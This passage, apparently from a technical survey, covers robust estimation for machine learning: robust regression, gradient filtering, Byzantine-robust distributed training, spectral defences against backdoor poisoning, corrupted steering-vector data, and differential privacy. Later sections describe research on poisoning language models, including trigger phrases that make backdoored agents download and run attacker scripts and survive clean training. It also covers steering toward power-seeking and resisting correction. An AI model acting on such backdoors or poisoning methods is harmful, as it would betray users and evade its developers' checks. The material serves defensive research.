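The simplest approach multiplies each x by its y. The products yx have mean β, so a robust mean of the products estimates β. But their variance is at least σ² + ‖β‖² in every direction, and a wider spread makes outliers harder to detect. With σ = 1 and a β of length 10, the products have a standard deviation of at least 10, so the error bound is about ten times as large as for a β near zero.

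Diakonikolas and colleagues removed this dependence on the length of β in their 2023 paper on Huber contamination. They use only points whose response is close to some value a. Among inliers with y = a exactly, x is Gaussian with

mean aβ/(σ² + ‖β‖²) and covariance I − ββᵀ/(σ² + ‖β‖²).

The mean points along β, so estimating it robustly and rescaling the result gives β. The mean algorithm also needs the covariance to be close to the identity. With σ = 1 and a β of length 0.1, the variance along β is 0.99, which is close enough. With a β of length 3 it is only 0.1. The method therefore begins with a rough estimate:

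1. Run an existing robust regression algorithm, whose error is at most O(σε log(1/ε)).
2. Subtract its predictions from the responses. The coefficients in the remaining regression problem are the error of the rough estimate, so they are small.
3. Keep points at random, favouring those whose new response is near a.
4. Estimate the mean of the kept covariates with the O(ε) mean algorithm.
5. Rescale this mean and add it to the rough estimate.

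Choosing a at random stops an adversary from concentrating the outliers there, as in the covariance algorithm with O(ε) error. The final error is O(σε), which is the best possible up to a constant. The algorithm needs about d/ε² samples and runs in almost linear time. Earlier polynomial-time algorithms had an extra factor of √log(1/ε) in their error.

Sometimes only the responses can be wrong, as when a survey records people's ages correctly but some of them misreport their income. For this case, Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, prove that the best possible error is of order

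σ(√(d/n) + ε/√log(nε²/d + e)),

where e is about 2.718. This goes to zero as n grows, even if ε stays fixed. With one covariate, the reason is easy to see. Outliers can shift the median response at a given x by about 1.25εσ, which changes the estimated slope by only 1.25εσ/x. Points with large x therefore determine the slope best, and the estimator discards the others. This is the opposite of the usual robust practice of trimming extreme points, and it is safe only because the covariates are clean.

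With many covariates, the estimator has to search over all directions, which is infeasible. Statistical query lower bounds suggest that no efficient algorithm can do better than order σε. With 100 covariates, a million points and ε = 0.1, the logarithm would reduce the outliers' share of the error by a factor of only about 2.2, so the loss is modest.

### Filtering gradients

Most models are too complicated for this reduction, but nearly all training methods use an average that a robust mean can replace. An example's loss measures how badly the model predicts it, and the goal of training is to minimise the average loss. The gradient of an example's loss is a vector, with one entry per parameter, that points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a small step against the average gradient.

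Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, replace the average with a robust mean at every step. They use the dimension-halving algorithm by Lai and colleagues, applied to the individual gradients. Their theorem requires the true loss to curve upwards in every direction, with curvature between two positive constants. Each step then multiplies the distance to the best parameters by some κ below 1 and adds an error of at most b from the gradient estimate. After t steps, the distance is at most

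κᵗ · (initial distance) + b/(1 − κ).

With κ = 0.5, b = 0.1 and an initial distance of 10, seven steps reduce the first term to 0.08, while the second stays at 0.2. An imperfect gradient therefore limits the final accuracy, but its errors don't accumulate without bound.

For linear regression with unlimited data and a corrupted fraction ε, the final error is of order √(ε log d). The method tolerates ε up to a constant times the squared ratio of the smallest covariate variance to the largest, divided by log d. If the largest variance is ten times the smallest, the tolerable ε is about a hundred times lower than for equal variances. In simulations, the algorithm stayed stuck at its starting point when ε was too high. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) shows more generally that accurate gradient estimates at every parameter value bound the excess loss, though not always as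 tightly as possible.

Prasad and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 38 people, reconstructing each face as a combination of 20 standard face images. They covered each test photograph with ten square blocks, which could hide up to 28% of its pixels. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the method's root-mean-square error was 0.09, compared with 0.13 for the best competing method and 0.21 for ordinary least squares. The best possible combination of the 20 images would have had an error of 0.05.

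Estimating a robust mean at every step is expensive. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, filter only after training has finished:

1. Train the model on the current data.
2. Compute each example's gradient at the trained parameters, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most, and score each example by its squared position along it.
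4. If the total score is below a threshold, return the model. Otherwise delete examples using the filter's random cutoff, and go back to step 1.

This works because the average gradient over the whole dataset is close to zero at the end of training. If the inliers' average gradient is g, the outliers' average must be −g(1 − ε)/ε to cancel it, which is nine times as long as g when ε = 0.1. Outliers that keep the model far from what training on the inliers alone would produce therefore create a large variance in the gradients.

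The theorem assumes that the inliers' gradients have variance at most s² in every direction, for all parameter values. With probability at least 9/10, Sever then stops at parameters where no small change can lower the true loss at a rate above O(s√ε), apart from any error left by the training method. The bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters. It implies that a convex loss is close to its minimum, but it implies much less for a neural network, because the loss can be nearly flat at parameters that give poor predictions.

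Diakonikolas and colleagues tested a simpler version that deletes a fixed share of the highest-scoring examples in each round. On a drug-design dataset with 410 covariates and 10% outliers, its mean squared error was 1.42. The error was 1.23 on clean data and between 1.51 and 2.33 with other defences, which scored examples by their distance from the mean, their loss or the length of their gradient, or fitted models to random subsets. With enough outliers, most of these defences did worse than deleting nothing, because they deleted mainly good examples.

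They also trained a spam filter on 4,137 emails. With 1% outliers, the worst attack raised Sever's error from 3% to 7.3%, while the other defences had errors of 13.4% to 20.5%. With 3% outliers, Sever's error reached 13.5%. Six of the 48 attacks caused this increase because the model at first classified some of the outliers correctly. Those outliers had zero gradient, so they didn't affect the score until Sever deleted other outliers and retrained. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4% for all six attacks.

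Sever works best when clean gradients vary about equally in all directions. In practice, a few directions often have much more variance than the rest, and that variance can mask outliers. The experiments somewhat favoured Sever, since they used the true ε to set the number of deletions and clean data to choose how strongly to regularise the model.

### Training on many machines

Large training jobs often divide the data among many machines. Each machine computes an average gradient on its own data and sends it to a server, which averages the results and updates the model. In federated learning the machines belong to different people or companies, and the server never sees their data. A Byzantine machine is one that can send anything, whether through a fault or on purpose. In the server's estimation problem, each machine's gradient is one data point and ε is the fraction of Byzantine machines.

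The simplest defence takes the median or trimmed mean of each gradient coordinate separately. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026) tests both against three kinds of false gradient, including true gradients with every sign reversed. The error fell quickly and then levelled off, and the two rules performed similarly.

The error settles at a level that depends on the dimension, for the same reason as in the earlier 400-dimensional example. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) derives the factor of √d for coordinate-wise rules, and *SpectralKrum* (2025) notes that an attacker can exploit it with a long vector that looks ordinary in every coordinate. According to *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026), with n examples per machine and noise of standard deviation σ₀, coordinate-wise rules have an error of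 order σ₀√(εd/n), while filtering reduces it to σ₀√(ε/n). Ignoring constants, these errors are 1 and 0.01 when σ₀ = 1, ε = 0.1, n = 1,000 and d = 10,000 parameters.

The geometric median seems to avoid the problem. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) states the standard bound. If all but a fraction θ of the machines' gradients lie within a distance r of the true gradient, the geometric median is within

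r(1 − θ)/√(1 − 2θ)

of it. The multiplier is only 1.03 at θ = 0.2, and papers in this field often call such a guarantee dimension-independent. But r is a distance in d dimensions. If the honest gradients have independent noise in every coordinate, r itself grows like √d, so the bound does too.

*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) similarly criticizes the usual definition of a robust aggregation rule, which measures the honest machines' disagreement by its total over all directions. A filter's error depends only on the disagreement in the single worst direction, which can reduce the error by a factor of √d when the disagreement is spread evenly.

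The Covariance-bound Agnostic Filter (CAF) comes from *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025). The usual filter needs an estimate of the inliers' variance, but CAF needs only an upper bound f on the number of Byzantine machines among n, with f below n/2. It starts by giving every machine a weight of 1 and lowers the weights in rounds, like the deterministic version of the usual filter. When the total weight falls below n − 2f, CAF returns the weighted mean from the round with the smallest top eigenvalue.

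Large models can't get the full √d improvement, because a training job usually has far fewer machines than the model has parameters. The gradients of 100 honest machines can vary along at most 100 perpendicular directions, so their total variance is at most 100 times the variance in the direction where they vary most. This bound therefore improves by at most a factor of 10, however many parameters the model has. If the gradients differ mainly along one direction, for instance because half the machines hold data in another language, the bound hardly improves.

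### Finding poisoned training examples

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds training examples that carry a small mark and a false label, such as pictures of trucks with one altered pixel, labelled as deer. The trained model then classifies any truck with that pixel as a deer. Its accuracy on clean test data doesn't fall, so the usual evaluation doesn't detect the attack.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use the variance test to find the outliers themselves. They train a network on the poisoned data and apply the test to its representations, the vectors that its inner layers compute from each picture. For each label, they find the direction in which the representations vary most, delete the 1.5ε share of pictures furthest out along it, and train a new network on the rest.

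The test fails on the raw pixels because clean pictures differ too much from each other. Training makes the poisoned pictures easier to find. The mark predicts the false label perfectly, so the network learns to represent the mark strongly. Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if clean and poisoned representations each have variance at most σ² in every direction and their means are at least σ√(6/ε) apart. At ε = 0.05, this distance is about 11σ. The poisoned pictures then add nearly 6σ² to the variance along the line between the means, which is enough to turn the top eigenvector towards that line.

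Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures with 5,000 training examples for each of ten labels. Out of 250 or 500 poisoned pictures, the method usually removed all or nearly all. In the worst case they highlight, it missed 57 of 250, but the retrained network misclassified only 2.0% of marked pictures, compared with 1.2% for a network trained only on clean data. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into a single, more varied label. They also tried gradient-based robust training methods, but these didn't reliably find the poisoned pictures. A likely reason is that the trained network fits poisoned pictures well, so their gradients are small.

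If clean representations vary much more in some directions than in others, the top eigenvector may be unrelated to the attack. Suppose the clean variance is 100 along one direction and 1 along another, and that poisoned pictures make up 5% of the data and lie 6 units from the clean mean along the second direction. The poisoned pictures raise the variance along that direction to only about 2.7, so the top eigenvector still points along the first. Whitening with the clean covariance would make the clean variance 1 in every direction, so the 2.7 would stand out.

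*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) adds this whitening step. It keeps only the k directions of largest variance, estimates the clean mean and covariance with the filters from *Being Robust*, whitens all the representations, and scores them by quantum entropy. To choose k, it tries many values and keeps the one with the highest average score after whitening with the covariance of the retained pictures. It uses the same comparison to identify which label the attacker is targeting.

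The table shows how often marked pictures still fooled the network after retraining. In attacks with several marks, each poisoned picture carries only one, which spreads the evidence over several directions.

| Attack | Poisoned pictures | No defence | Top direction only | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89% | 88% | 0.1% |
| Two pixels, used separately | 500 | 99% | 91% | 0.0% |
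| Three pixels, used separately | 250 | 91% | 37% | 0.0% |
| Faint stripes | 500 | 98% | 98% | 0.4% |

The top-direction method did much better in its original paper with 250 poisoned pictures, but that paper used different marks and mostly different labels. The method's success seems to depend heavily on such details.

The robust covariance estimate was essential. Whitening with the ordinary sample covariance erases the signal, because it makes the total variance exactly 1 in every direction, including the direction of the attack. With 125 poisoned pictures and two striped patterns, the version using the ordinary covariance removed none of the poisoned pictures, while SPECTRE removed 124. But no theorem guarantees this success. Estimating a covariance in the original 4,096 dimensions at ε = 0.05 would take about 7 billion samples, ignoring constants. Even in 20 dimensions it would take about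 160,000, and each label has only 5,000.

SPECTRE was much less reliable in a later test by other researchers, reported in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023). The paper studies attacks on distillation, which compresses a training set into a few synthetic examples. SPECTRE separated clean from poisoned examples well on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, but not on CIFAR-10. On STL10, another image collection, its accuracy never exceeded 50%, even though it was given the label to examine.

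*Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* uses SPECTRE to choose which participants to trust. It trains a second model on only their data and stops early, before the model learns a backdoor. The paper proves that this prevents the backdoor in a simplified setting, and describes the proof as the first theoretical justification for defences based on robust covariance estimation.

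All of these defences work only if the poisoned examples differ from clean ones in the mean or covariance of their representations. If both nearly match, neither a better covariance estimate nor a larger sample will reveal the poisoned data.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector changes how a language model behaves without retraining it. Researchers build one from pairs of answers to the same prompts, where one answer shows a behaviour such as power-seeking and the other doesn't. They run both answers through the model and record the activations, which are the vectors that one of its layers computes. The steering vector is the average activation for answers that show the behaviour minus the average for those that don't. Adding it to the activations as the model writes strengthens the behaviour, and subtracting it weakens the behaviour.

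*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when some of the pairs are corrupted. The experiments used three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and six behaviours: coordinating with other AIs, preferring immediate rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, trying to survive, and resisting correction. Each behaviour had 1,000 pairs, 800 for building the vector and 200 for testing it. The main measure was how strongly the model preferred the answer that showed the behaviour.

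They corrupted the pairs in three ways. If s is the clean steering vector, simple averaging has the following effects:

- Replacing pairs with random text gives roughly (1 − ε)s, because the random activations largely cancel between the two averages.
- Swapping the two answers in a pair gives (1 − 2ε)s.
- Inserting pairs for another behaviour, whose own steering vector is t, gives (1 − ε)s + εt.

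Random text and swapped answers mainly shorten the steering vector. Swapping leaves 60% of its length at ε = 0.2 and 20% at ε = 0.4. Inserting examples of another behaviour also turns the vector. If s and t, the vectors for the intended and other behaviours, are perpendicular and equally long, 20% corruption turns the steering vector 14 degrees towards t and adds a fifth of t to it.

Up to 10–20% corruption of any kind did little harm to the intended behaviour. Anderson and colleagues suggest that steering works for a cone of directions around the ideal one, so a small change in direction hardly matters. Above 20%, swapped answers often weakened steering substantially, while random text still had little effect in most cases.

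Coordinated insertion was the most harmful, particularly when the two behaviours had opposing vectors. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the vectors for coordinating with other AIs and for resisting correction have a cosine of −0.67. If the vectors were equally long, replacing 30% of the coordination data with data for resisting correction would halve the push towards coordination and remove three quarters of the push against resisting correction. In the experiments, the intended behaviour likewise weakened and the inserted one grew stronger, although in a few cases the two larger models didn't pick up the inserted behaviour.

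Replacing both averages with the Lee–Valiant estimator, which gives less weight to points far from the centre, removed most of the damage. With random text, the results were indistinguishable from those on clean data up to 30% corruption. With swapped answers, they were nearly the same as on clean data except at 40%. The estimator also worked well when the inserted behaviour had an opposing vector, and it changed almost nothing on clean data.

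The estimator probably helps because bad answers tend to lie slightly further from the centre. Suppose activations are typically 10 units from their own group's average, the two groups' averages are 6 units apart, and an attacker swaps 20% of the pairs. Within each group, the good answers are then about 10.1 units from the corrupted average, and the swapped ones about 11.1. Giving less weight to distant points therefore reduces the influence of the swapped answers more than that of the good ones.

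Most of the other robust estimators did almost no better than the plain average. Median of means, for example, averages the answers within groups, and at 20% corruption a group of 80 contains about 16 bad ones. Quantum entropy scoring, the most reliable method in Anderson and Phillips's earlier tests on embeddings, often found no outliers. Anderson and colleagues blame the non-Gaussian shape of the activations and probably also the shortage of data, since the vectors can have 4,096 coordinates and there were only 800 pairs.

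With a larger dataset of 8,068 training pairs, the results varied less between runs, but corruption did about as much harm as before, and the Lee–Valiant estimator still removed only part of that harm. The shape of the data therefore seems to matter more than the number of pairs.

The Lee–Valiant estimator can also make a steering vector worse. The vectors for seeking wealth and seeking power have a cosine similarity of 0.77, and inserted power-seeking answers aren't reliably further from the centre than genuine wealth-seeking ones. In this case the estimator gave less weight to the genuine answers and turned the vector further towards power-seeking. Its results were inconsistent across similar pairs of behaviours, although it usually weakened the inserted behaviour.

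Swapped answers and random text hardly change the steering vector's direction, so adjusting its length on a small set of trusted examples would undo most of the damage. Inserted behaviours are harder to notice, because the vector may still affect the intended behaviour normally, and corrupted vectors barely changed the models' scores on a short test of general knowledge. Someone checking a steering vector should therefore also measure its effect on behaviours it isn't supposed to change.

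## What the guarantees say about a trained model

The guarantee for an arbitrary Gaussian is a conditional statement. Suppose that

- the clean points are independent draws from a Gaussian,
- an adversary has replaced at most a fraction ε of them, where ε is below some small constant, and
- n is at least d²/ε², up to constant and logarithmic factors.

If the theorem's conditions hold, then with high probability the fitted Gaussian is within O(ε log(1/ε)) of the true one in total variation. If any condition fails, the theorem gives no bound. The theorem also covers only a mean and a covariance, so we need a further argument to draw conclusions about how a trained model behaves.

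### Checking the conditions against training data

The Gaussian condition is hard to state for a language model, because the training data are sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) and nobody has a formula for the distribution of clean text. We can apply an estimator to vectors that the model computes from the text, but these aren't Gaussian either, which probably explains why most robust estimators had so little effect in the steering experiments. If we assume only that the variance is bounded, the error rises to order √ε, and we still need to know the bound, which means measuring the variance of clean vectors on a clean sample.

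Nobody knows what fraction ε of web text is corrupted. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training corpus. The estimate covers only Wikipedia. It also isn't clear what to count as corrupted, since a web page can be out of date or partisan without being clearly wrong.

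The sample size is the easiest condition to meet, at least in raw count. For vectors with 4,096 coordinates and ε = 0.27%, d²/ε² is about 2.3 trillion. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on a small language model, describes a training set of 13 trillion tokens. One vector per token would be enough if the vectors were independent, but vectors from neighbouring tokens in the same document are far from independent.

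### Events rarer than ε

Even if all three conditions held, a total variation distance of ε would still allow an event with probability below ε to vanish or become several times more common.

Suppose two language models receive the same prompts and give the same answers, except when a prompt contains a trigger phrase, which happens once in a million prompts. One model then answers normally and the other does whatever an attacker wants. The two distributions of prompts and answers are at most 10⁻⁶ apart in total variation, even though the models can answer completely differently when the phrase appears. In general, if the phrase appears with frequency q, a total variation distance of ε allows the probability of any given behaviour on prompts with the phrase to differ by up to ε/q. For q = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.01, this bound is 10,000, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ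 by more than 1. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.1 would require an ε of 10⁻⁷.

The trigger's low frequency does not make it safe, because the attacker decides when to use it. The low frequency also makes the trigger hard to find by testing, since we would need about three million random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. No estimator can guarantee an error below order ε, so the bound cannot rule out an event about as common as the outliers.

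This problem is smaller for Gaussians because the mean and variance determine both the centre and the tails. If two Gaussians with variance 1 are 0.01 apart in total variation, their means differ by only 0.025. Moving the mean from 0 to 0.025 raises the probability of a value above 4 from about 3.2 to 3.5 in 100,000. This protection depends on the assumed Gaussian shape, which text does not have.

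Manoj and Blum (2021) formalize the gap for classifiers in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. Suppose all ordinary inputs lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Two linear classifiers can then agree on every ordinary input but disagree on inputs outside the subspace. The attacker takes examples of one class, adds the same perpendicular vector to each, gives them the other class's label and puts them in the training set. A learner that fits all the training data will classify ordinary inputs correctly but misclassify inputs of the first class when the vector is added. A random vector usually works if there are enough spare dimensions. The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the complexity of the classifiers and the desired success rate, but not on the number of clean examples, so the poisoned fraction can be arbitrarily small if the training set is large enough.

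Memorization capacity is the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a classifier can label arbitrarily while still labeling ordinary inputs correctly. Some simple learning problems have no memorization capacity, so a backdoor can't succeed on them. Large neural networks presumably have a lot of it.

### How much poison a language model needs

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the others, all from the two smallest sizes, on half or double that amount. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each contained the start of an ordinary document, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents and worked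 at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. Similarly, when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing chat model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

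Corrupting a fraction ε = 0.00016% of the samples would have no noticeable effect on a robust mean. If we took one independent 4,096-coordinate vector for each of the largest model's 260 billion tokens, sampling noise alone would give the mean an error of about 0.00013, or 80 times ε.

However, a model is easy to teach to produce gibberish, and the study did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a more dangerous backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. This later training included imitation of good examples, learning from preferences and reinforcement learning. When the trigger appears, the backdoored agent downloads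 and runs a script from the attacker.

One trigger was a rare string of characters, which the attacker has to plant where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user's own request might include. The table shows the share of test prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command after all the clean training.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
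|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The poisoned documents behind these figures stated the rule in ordinary prose. Documents that imitated conversations were much less effective, reaching only 3.2% for the file path in the largest model. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. Before the clean training, the largest poisoned models scored 58.5% on general benchmarks and an unpoisoned model scored 58.3%, so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the poisoning.

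In single runs with the rare string and the largest model, success fell from 20.0% at a poison rate of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%. It was 1.4% at 0.0005%, which is 2,500 documents. Hu and colleagues kept the size of the corpus fixed, so the number of poisoned documents and their fraction of the corpus fell together, and we can't tell which was responsible. But 2,500 documents barely worked, so 250 is not a universal threshold. More complicated behaviours may need more poison.

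Studies differ on how model size affects the amount of poisoning that survives later clean training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes poison in public web discussions that favours one of two named entities, with no trigger. In a model with 65 million parameters, poisoning rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% raised the preference for the favoured entity by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points. Clean fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in that model and under 15% in models ten to twenty times as large. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, larger models kept more of the backdoor. The results likely differ because clean fine-tuning can correct a preference that shows up on ordinary prompts but does not affect behaviour that needs a trigger.

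Later training can strengthen a backdoor. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, poisoned fine-tuning data to teach models to call a tool that the attacker controls. At first, the models called it only 0–0.2% of the time. After reinforcement learning on unmodified data, they called it 40–98% of the time on prompts like those in training and 13–30% of the time on others. The tool returned correct answers, so calling it earned a higher reward.

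### When clean data makes poison stronger

In robust estimation, adding clean points lowers ε and can only improve the bound. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where adding clean data instead increases the effect of the corrupted data on a model. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing any German, for a user called Michael. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the fine-tuned copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

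Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect, so longer training doesn't explain this. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 59% when 30% of them were poisoned, and disappeared when all or none were. The number of poisoned lists also mattered, since with 100,000 clean lists the model needed about 500 poisoned ones. No bound that increases with ε can capture how the effect depended on the poisoned fraction, because the effect rose and then fell as the fraction grew.

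Their explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine the task (continuing a list of numbers) with the name Michael, so the model can't tell which of the two goes with German, and it is easier to attribute German to the task. Clean lists show the task without German, which leaves only the name. A simple regression model gives the strength of the backdoor as

1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

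where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, and a and c are constants. With the values they use for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. General instruction data in place of the clean lists had no effect.

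Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in a small image classifier and, more weakly, with examples of cheating on tests, where misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% under the prompt used with those examples. The language experiments used two small models, and nearly all of them trained only a small set of added parameters, so we don't know how common the effect is in large training runs. But the results do undermine the idea of judging examples as good or bad one at a time, because the same 5,000 lists are harmless in one dataset and harmful in another.

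### What still holds for averages

The worst-case bounds are still correct. If two distributions are within ε in total variation, the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 differs by at most ε between them. Error rates on ordinary prompts are averages of this kind, and a robust mean similarly limits the error in average gradients and steering vectors. The bound holds for every strategy within the adversary's budget, so we don't have to guess what the attacker wants or what the trigger looks like. A defence built to find one kind of trigger has no such guarantee against other kinds.

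We can also compute the variance certificate from the data we have, but it relies on an assumption about the inliers that we can't confirm from the same data.

Some harms are changes in an average, and for these the fraction of poisoned data is the right thing to measure. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), for example, studies how much worse a model predicts clean text as the poison rate rises. It describes this decline as a power of the rate, with an exponent that depends on the model and how long it has trained.

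Sampling a rare event on purpose also makes it common in the data. Averaging an agent's behavior over 10,000 prompts that all contain file paths reveals a lot about how it handles file paths, but it is hard to think of the right prompts to collect.

An attack can succeed even when it hardly moves the average gradient. The theorem by Prasad and colleagues assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, which keeps gradient errors from building up. Clean data provide no such curvature for parameters that matter only when the trigger is present, so even tiny errors in those parameters can add up over many steps.

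### Supervised learning at the optimal error

*Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) reaches the best possible average error for classification when an adversary replaces a fraction ε of the labelled examples, changing inputs as well as labels. The learner knows that some rule from a given class labels the clean data perfectly. The obvious method, choosing the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the corrupted data, can have an error of 2ε because the chosen rule may be wrong on clean examples that make up a fraction ε of the corrupted data, and also on the fraction ε that the adversary removed.

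A randomised classifier can halve this error. Suppose two rules disagree only about a single input, which makes up 10% of the data. An adversary who can replace 5% of the data changes the label on half the copies of that input, so both rules fit equally well. A classifier that always gives the same answer may be wrong on the whole 10%, while one that picks between the two labels with equal probability is wrong on 5% on average.

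Earlier in 2026, Blanc showed how to achieve an error of ε + γ in general, for any small γ, solving a problem that had been open for more than two decades. Blanc's method calculates how much corruption would explain the data if each candidate rule were true, then searches for a single random classifier whose error relative to each rule is at most about the amount calculated for that rule. This search was too slow to run, so Klivans and colleagues replace it with a series of rounds. Each round uses a weighted majority vote of the candidates as its classifier, then shifts weight towards candidates for which that classifier's error exceeds the permitted amount. The final classifier picks a round at random and uses that round's vote.

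The first algorithm runs in polynomial time given a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest mistakes on any labelled dataset. For linear classifiers, finding that rule is NP-hard in the worst case. A second algorithm avoids this subroutine when the clean inputs are Gaussian, but its running time is about d^(1/γ²), or d^100 at γ = 0.1, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors in the exponent.

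Both algorithms also need a sample of unlabelled inputs that is known to be clean, and nobody has one for web text. The error is still an average over ordinary inputs, so a low error does not rule out failures on rare ones.

### The link to differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the result of an algorithm. An algorithm satisfies it if, for any two datasets that differ in one example and any set S of possible results,

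P(result from the first dataset is in S) ≤ e^b · P(result from the second is in S) + δ.

The number b is the privacy budget (usually written ε), and δ is tiny or zero. If δ is zero and the datasets differ in k examples, the factor becomes e^(kb). Ma, Zhu and Hsu point out in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) that this limits any attacker who changes at most k training examples.

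This limit is a multiple of the original probability, so unlike a total variation bound, it stays small for rare events. For example, if private training on clean data almost never produces a model with a particular backdoor, then private training on slightly poisoned data almost never does either.

The protection weakens quickly as the number of poisoned sequences, k, grows. Google trained the billion-parameter VaultGemma model with a budget of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. If clean training would produce a certain backdoor with probability one in a million, the upper bound on its probability after poisoning, e^(2k) times one in a million, exceeds 1 at seven poisoned sequences. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' study would fill about 410 sequences. With that many, keeping the probability below 1% would take a budget of about 0.02, ignoring δ. Even a budget of 2 hurts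 performance. *VaultGemma* reports a score of 11% on a set of trivia questions, compared with 40% for a non-private model of the same size.

The actual protection may be stronger than the bound guarantees, since the attacks that Ma and colleagues tried did less damage than the bound allows. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) also calls the bound loose, but describes earlier results against backdoors as unpromising.

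Privacy and robustness are much more closely linked for parameter estimation. If a private estimator fails on clean data with probability β, then it fails with probability at most e^(kb)·β after k samples are changed. So if β is small enough, the estimator is automatically robust to k corruptions.

The reverse construction turns a robust estimator into a private one. Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, and Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, found it independently:

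1. Give each possible answer a score, equal to the smallest number of data points that someone would have to change to make the robust estimator return it.
2. Pick an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(−b·score/2).

Changing one data point changes each score by at most 1, which makes the random choice private. If the estimator tolerates a corrupted fraction ε, every inaccurate answer has a score above εn, so its weight is below e^(−bεn/2). The number of clearly different inaccurate answers grows exponentially with d, so the random choice is likely to pick an accurate answer once εnb is well above d. The private estimator is then about as accurate as the robust one at a corrupted fraction of d/(nb), up to logarithmic factors. For 400 coordinates, 40,000 points and b = 1, that fraction is 1%.

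In low dimensions, Asi and colleagues prove that the best private error and the best robust error at this corrupted fraction are essentially the same. Scoring every possible answer is usually infeasible, but Hopkins and colleagues make the method run in polynomial time for Gaussians. Their estimator is private and robust at once, and learns the whole distribution to within α + Õ(ε) in total variation from about

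d²/α² + d²/(αb) + log(1/δ)/b

samples. With α = 0.1 and b = 1, privacy adds only about a tenth to the usual d²/α². *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) uses the link in both directions, to build private algorithms and to show that some private problems are computationally hard.

Privacy has to hold for every possible dataset, while robustness only has to hold when most of the data come from a well-behaved distribution. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) adds that a private algorithm must be insensitive to changes in the inliers. A filter that deletes a slightly different set of points when one inlier moves can be robust without being private.

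### Inputs altered after training

All of these guarantees concern corrupted training data. They don't protect against someone altering an input once the model is in use, even if every training example was correct and the true mean and covariance are known exactly. Suppose a classifier adds up the 400 coordinates of a standard Gaussian input, divides by 20 and checks the sign of the result, which has a standard deviation of 1. Moving each coordinate by 0.1 in the direction opposite to that sign shifts the result by 400 × 0.1/20 = 2, which is enough to change the classifier's answer for most inputs.

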